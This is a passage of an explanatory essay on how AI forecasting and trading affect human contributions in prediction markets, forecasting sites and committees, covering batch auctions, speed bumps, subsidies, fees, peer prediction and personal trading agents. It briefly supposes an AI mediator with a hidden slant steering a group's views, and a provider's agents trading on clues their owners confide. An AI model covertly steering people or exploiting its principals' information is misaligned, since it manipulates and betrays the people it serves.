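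In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that participation fell on Stack Overflow but not in comparable groups on the discussion site Reddit. They suggest that social ties kept people on Reddit. If so, a committee whose members know each other may keep its human contributors better than a site that people visit only for answers.

### Facts and values

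The AI in the jury example deserves 3.4 votes because it is right more often. But when a town is choosing between funding a bridge and a school, there may be no correct answer against which to measure anyone's accuracy. If the AI forecasts traffic and exam results better than anyone in the room, the council should give those forecasts extra weight. That doesn't entitle the AI to more votes on how much an hour of commuting matters compared with a child's education.

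Some philosophers hold that moral questions have correct answers. If so, a better reasoner might be right about them more often. But without an agreed way to check the answers, nobody can establish how often an AI is right. It can still offer arguments, and people can accept the ones they find convincing.

Real decisions usually mix questions of fact with questions of value. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, describes how the US changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. An AI might predict more accurately than doctors how many years each patient would gain from a transplant. Whether those years should count for more than time already spent waiting is a question of values, and a rule that maximised years gained could discriminate against older patients. Experts, patients and advocates took 20 years to settle on a formula with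 ten variables.

Groups can also pool their knowledge less well when they treat a factual question as a matter of opinion. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, a study in which students discussed a murder mystery, proposes that groups are less likely to overlook facts only some members know when they believe the question has a demonstrably correct answer. A council that separates "will it open by June?" from "is it worth the money?" may therefore hear more of what its members know about the first question.

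Agreement isn't always a good goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, which doesn't say that discussion should aim at consensus. An AI mediator can also change what people want. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people that used the Habermas Machine, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements caused such shifts, but a mediator with a hidden slant could steer a group through the same process.

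People also have private information about their own values. The Habermas Machine predicts how each member would rank statements, and the essay warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. In the experiments, members ranked the leading statements themselves and could reject ones the AI had predicted they would like. A system that skipped this step to save time would use its predictions in place of their votes.

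## Rules that could keep human information flowing

Markets, forecasting sites and committees can adopt rules to protect what people contribute, but each rule addresses one way of losing human knowledge and may do nothing about the others.

### Auctions that ignore speed

When news makes a market maker's offers on an order book outdated, the maker races to cancel them before other firms trade on them. Against four equally fast firms, the maker loses 80% of the time. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim propose replacing the order book with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price, so arriving earlier within the interval brings no advantage.

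Suppose news raises the value of the bridge contract to 60 cents while a maker is still offering 100 shares at 52. On an order book, the fastest trader buys them and gains 8 cents a share. In a batch auction, the maker can usually cancel before the interval ends. Even if it doesn't, the traders who want its shares have to outbid each other.

| Order | Shares | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's old offer to sell | 100 | At least 52 cents |
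| First fast trader's bid | 100 | At most 58 cents |
| Second fast trader's bid | 100 | At most 59 cents |

At any price between 58 and 59 cents, buyers want exactly the 100 shares on offer. If the exchange picks the midpoint, the second trader pays 58.5 cents, so the maker loses 1.5 cents a share instead of 8. With more rivals bidding, the price would get closer to 60 cents. Makers who expect smaller losses can quote narrower spreads.

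The best evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which made the opposite change in March 2020, replacing auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 of the exchange's largest stocks with similar Korean ones, to allow for the pandemic. Market makers' losses from adverse selection rose by 36.4%, while the part of what they charged that covers other costs and profits fell by 10.9%. Overall, trading became 5.1% more expensive, although costs in less traded stocks hardly changed. Measures of price efficiency gave mixed results.

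Other researchers interpret the same event differently. Aldridge cites a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which continuous trading improved liquidity and price efficiency for small and medium-sized companies, though individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. The TRADE reports that Citadel Securities, a market maker with a commercial interest in the question, also found that continuous trading worked better. Taiwan's interval was five seconds, so none of these results shows how auctions with very short intervals, such as a tenth of a second, would perform.

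*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that auctions also make people wait and leave them unsure whether they will trade. In Europe, where short auctions run alongside order books, regulators found in 2019 that traders had tied 99.9% of auction orders to prices set elsewhere, according to Aldridge. Such auctions protect slow traders, but their prices come from the markets they are meant to improve on.

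### Speed bumps

A speed bump keeps the order book but delays incoming orders. If the delay applies only to takers, makers get time to cancel outdated offers. In *Securing Passive Liquidity*, Le Moign (2024) studied such a delay on the derivatives exchange Eurex and reviewed results from two other exchanges.

| Exchange | Delay | Effect on spreads |
|---|---|---|
| IEX (US shares) | 0.35 milliseconds for all incoming orders | Fell by about 3% |
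| TSX Alpha (Canadian shares) | 1–3 milliseconds, but traders could pay to skip it | Rose by 0.6 hundredths of a percentage point |
| Eurex (French share options) | 3 milliseconds for takers only | Quoted spreads fell by 15.9% |

The Eurex result is less impressive than it looks. The spread traders actually paid fell by only 0.6%, and trading volume fell by 5.1%. Spreads also narrowed on Euronext, a rival exchange with no speed bump. Le Moign suggests that stronger competition between the two may explain this, but something unrelated to the speed bump could also have narrowed spreads on both exchanges.

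A speed bump can also move costs to other exchanges. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2016) found that after TSX Alpha added one, traders who posted quotes there earned more, while traders who accepted quotes across the Canadian market paid more. Other researchers found no effect on costs across the market.

Polymarket has adopted a longer delay of 250 milliseconds for takers. According to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming*, takers can't cancel during the delay. Otherwise a bot could send an order, watch the price for a quarter of a second and cancel if the price moved against it.

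### An AI that understands more

These rules help market makers who will learn the news a moment later. If an AI has worked out from delivery records that the bridge will open on time, a maker who hasn't done this analysis won't know it three milliseconds or five seconds later. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) shows that the part of the spread that covers losses to better-informed traders is the same in a batch auction as on an order book.

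Batching can even make trading more expensive. In one of their examples, with numbers adapted to the bridge contract, the contract is worth 50 cents, each purchase raises its expected value by 10 cents, and one or two buyers will arrive, with equal chances. A seller with two shares would break even by offering one at 60 cents and the other at 70. If it asks 65 for the cheaper share instead, it gains 5 cents whenever only one buyer arrives.

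A rival could undercut it by offering a share at 62 cents, which would earn 2 cents if there were only one buyer. With two buyers, the rival's extra share would lower the auction price to 65 cents when each share was worth 70, so the rival would lose 5 cents. The rival would lose 1.5 cents on average, so competition doesn't remove the markup. Eibelshäuser and Smetak solve this by letting sellers make their offers depend on how many buyers turn up.

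Batching orders into auctions can still protect research from order anticipation. If nobody sees orders until the auction ends, a researcher can put her whole purchase into one auction, and an AI can't buy ahead of her. If she needs several auctions, the first result may reveal that she is buying. Auctions might also keep a market open. Aldridge cites Madhavan's 1992 finding that pooling orders can sustain trading even when the presence of better-informed traders would close a continuous market.

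### Paying for liquidity

If market makers can't profit on a question, a sponsor can fund an LMSR, but an AI may collect much of the subsidy. In the earlier research example, the reporter spent $50 on phone calls. With b at 1,000 dollars, she earned only $35 from trading because an AI worked out her news when the price reached 55 cents. Trading profits grow in proportion to b, so raising b to about 1,425 would cover her costs. The sponsor could then lose up to 1,425 × ln 2, or about $987.

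| Price at which the AI infers her news | b needed | Sponsor's maximum loss | Sponsor's expected loss | Part of the expected loss that goes to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 608 | $421 | $50 | $0 |
| 58 cents | 969 | $672 | $80 | $30 |
| 55 cents | 1,424 | $987 | $117 | $67 |
| 52 cents | 3,288 | $2,279 | $270 | $220 |

In the 55-cent case, more than half of the subsidy goes to an AI that found out nothing. Helping the reporter trade before the AI can react would cost less. With b at 608, she needs about $310 to move the price from 50 to 70 cents in a single purchase. The sponsor could lend her the money, but she has a 30% chance of losing all of it.

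The sponsor can also avoid paying for what an AI already knows. For example, the council secretary needs to earn $2.50 to make trading worth her time after an AI has moved the price to 94%, which requires a b of about 283. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor expects to pay the AI $133 for moving the price to 94% with public information. If the sponsor instead buys an AI forecast for a dollar or two and opens the market at 94%, it saves the $133, and the remaining subsidy goes to people who improve on the AI's forecast. But its maximum loss rises from $196 to about $800, because traders might discover that the bridge will be late.

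### Liquidity that adapts, and fees for takers

A sponsor normally has to choose b, the liquidity parameter, before knowing how much people will trade. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) presents a market maker that blends several versions of a formula like the LMSR, each with a different level of liquidity. It shifts towards the more liquid versions when trading is heavy, so that orders move the price less, and shifts back as its potential losses build up. Its maximum loss is at most about that of the version with the largest possible loss, plus a fixed amount that depends on how it blends them.

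Shifting between versions could give traders a risk-free profit, so the market maker charges a fee to prevent this. The fee can make very small trades unprofitable for someone like the secretary, who expects to earn only a few dollars. Nueve and colleagues tested the design only in simulations. The design also reacts to trading activity whether or not the trades contain new information, so busy bots could attract liquidity to questions that nobody is researching.

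In January 2026, Polymarket began charging takers a fee on its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets to discourage bots that exploit outdated prices, according to Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*. The Defiant's *Polymarket Bets on Degens* reports that the company promised to pass all the money to makers. Dune, a blockchain data company, puts the fees at $24 million in three months. Polymarket extended them to more markets in late March.

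The fees help market makers absorb losses to better-informed traders, but researchers pay them too. Kalshi's taker fee consumed about a third of what the engineer would otherwise have kept. Fees therefore do the least harm in very short-lived markets, where human research rarely matters and fast bots do most of the trading.

### Paying people for what they add

A sponsor could skip the market and pay for improvements to an AI's forecast. It would ask a person privately for her own probability and, once the outcome is known, pay her

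k · ln( her probability ÷ the AI's probability )

using the probabilities that she and the AI gave to what actually happened. The constant k sets the size of the payments. This is an LMSR with a single trader, so she does best by giving her honest estimate. No other trader can watch her and take part of the reward, and anyone who copies the AI's forecast earns exactly nothing.

If the AI's forecast is 50% and k is $608, the reporter expects to earn the $50 that her phone calls cost. But when she forecasts 70%, she receives $204 if the event happens and owes $310 if it doesn't. Few people would accept that risk. The sponsor could add a fixed payment large enough to cover her possible loss, but then people who know nothing would sign up to collect it. The sponsor would therefore have to invite only people with a good record or a plausible source of information.

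Paying for each improvement separately also fails when clues are useful only together. In the two-coin contract, someone who has seen one coin would earn nothing, even though the person who has seen the other coin needs that clue. The sponsor would have to reward them jointly.

Some questions never get a checkable answer, or get one years too late. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Suppose two inspectors report whether bridge bearings are worn. Half the bearings are worn, and each inspector judges 80% correctly. If both are honest, they agree on 68% of bearings. Paying them whenever they agree would encourage honesty, but they could earn more by always saying "worn". A better score subtracts from their agreement rate how often one inspector's answer about one bearing matches the other's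 about a different bearing.

| What both inspectors do | Agreement on the same bearing | Agreement on different bearings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they see | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Always say "worn" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Repeat the same chatbot's answers | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The last row assumes that the chatbot calls half of the bearings worn. The inspectors then earn far more by copying the chatbot than by looking at the bearings. The sponsor can fix this by also running the chatbot and comparing only bearings for which the chatbot gave the same answer. Copying then scores 0, while honest inspectors score about 12 if the chatbot is also right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The fix works only if the sponsor knows which chatbot people are using.

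Peer prediction suits facts that several people can observe. If the secretary is the only person who knows about the permit, nobody else's answer can confirm hers.

### Charging the winners

An exchange could tax its most successful traders, as Betfair did, and use the money to subsidise market makers or research. The tax's effect on a researcher depends on how the exchange defines profit. With b at 1,000 and no AI watching, the reporter has a 70% chance of gaining $336 and a 30% chance of losing $511. Her average profit is $82, or $32 after the cost of her phone calls.

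A 20% charge on each winning bet would cost her $47 on average, so she would stop. A 20% charge on her net profit over many questions would cost only $16, and she would carry on.

Neither kind of charge favours people over AI. The reporter can bear a charge of up to 39% on net profit, while an AI that did the same research for $5 could bear about 94%. A charge high enough to deter the AI would therefore be far more than enough to drive her out. A bookmaker's betting limits similarly stop careful researchers as well as bots.

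### Asking people before the AI answers

On forecasting sites and in committees, the simplest protection against copying is to ask people first. Each person enters a probability and any relevant fact they think isn't public, and the platform locks the entry before showing the AI's forecast. People can then revise, but the platform keeps their original forecasts as a human-only pool. It then combines that pool with the AI's forecast, using weights based on past accuracy.

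A committee can do the same by having members write down their votes before the AI speaks. Averaging would waste a private fact such as the secretary's news, so the platform should pass it to the AI.

The procedure takes people longer, and those who know that an AI's answer is coming may not try hard. They can also ask a chatbot at home. If some of the 25 forecasters in the earlier example secretly enter the AI's forecast as their own, and the platform keeps using the same weights, the AI's forecast gets more weight than the platform assigned it.

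| People who secretly copy the AI | Typical error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 15 | 3.8 points |
| All 25 | 5.0 points |

A platform doesn't need to catch everyone who copies the AI's forecast, because a few copiers do little harm. Copying is also hard to detect, since good forecasters often agree with a good AI. Paying people for improvements on the AI's forecast removes the financial reason to copy it and, unlike a ban on AI use, leaves them free to use AI for research.

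Where independence matters most, organisers can bring people together in a room without phones. Courts already forbid jurors to do their own research. But such meetings cost too much for a platform with thousands of small questions.

### Checking that participants are people

A human-only pool also needs protection against operators who create many accounts. If a site takes the median of 25 people's forecasts, anyone who adds 26 fake accounts can choose the result. Platforms can guard against this by requiring "proof of personhood", which means showing that each account belongs to a different person. They can check identity documents, ask existing members to vouch for new ones, or use a service such as World, which scans people's irises.

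These checks limit each person to one account, but they can't show who did the thinking. A verified person can paste in a chatbot's answer or rent out the account. Checks may also drive away people with sensitive information. The council secretary might share what she knows only if nobody can connect it to her name. A platform would therefore do better to accept a credential that confirms she is a unique person without revealing who she is.

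Markets need protection against duplicate accounts less than votes or medians do. A trader who splits $1,000 among ten accounts can't move the price more than they could with one account, unless the market limits how much each account can bet.

### Giving your clue to your own agent

People could also use AI to stay in the market. The secretary's clue about the permit is worth 88 cents. If telling a trading agent about it takes only 25 cents' worth of her time, she can profit from the clue as long as the agent costs less than 63 cents to run.

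Such agents already exist for shares. In May, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, with plans to add event contracts later (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood (2026) reports that customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for agents by late September. The company then announced agents built into its app, which by default ask the customer to approve each trade. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the built-in agents are meant for all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers and run on a few models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If most customers rely on the same few models, their agents may make the same mistakes at the same time.

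An agent also has to give its owner's clue enough weight. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) gave two OpenAI models the same anonymous financial data on 50 cases and, for each case, a hypothetical private estimate of the company's next earnings. When the data included past share returns, the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the private estimate than GPT-5.2 did.

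This can be sensible, because a model that learns more from public data has less to learn from a clue that overlaps with that data. But less private information then reaches the price. In Shimao's market model, more capable AI made prices about 16% less precise as a guide to new private information once traders had retrained their algorithms. However, people who couldn't analyse the public data themselves learned more from prices than before. The secretary's permit doesn't overlap with anything public, so a good agent should give it full weight.

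The agent must also avoid giving the clue away. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) discusses an Anthropic project in which about seventy employees let Claude agents bargain for them. The paper points out that what an agent needs to know to represent someone differs from what it should tell the other side. If the secretary's agent explains in a public comment why it is buying, other traders can move the price before it finishes buying.

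The company that runs the agent may see the clue before any other trader does. Robinhood warns customers who connect an outside agent that the AI provider's terms govern any data they share with it, and that Robinhood doesn't supervise these agents. Suppose the clerk, the foreman and the secretary in the original bridge example all use agents from one provider. With b at 100, the provider could combine their clues and move the price from 50% to 89% itself, making an expected profit of $34 and leaving the three of them with none.

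The price would be just as accurate as if the three had traded, so human information would have reached it. But the provider would have gotten the reward, leaving them little reason to look for clues again or share them with their agents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to trade on what customers tell their agents. Still, a provider in this position could see even more than the AI that watched the reporter, because it wouldn't need to infer anything from trades.

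Brokers in the US generally may not trade ahead of their customers' orders. Regulators could apply a similar rule to AI providers, covering both customers' orders and what they tell their agents. They could also forbid providers to sell that information or pass it to an affiliated fund. Breaches would be hard to detect if a provider also had a trading business with its own forecasts. A customer could avoid the problem by running a model on her own computer, but it would probably be weaker than the provider's best. In Galanis's experiment, the weaker agents lost money to the stronger ones.
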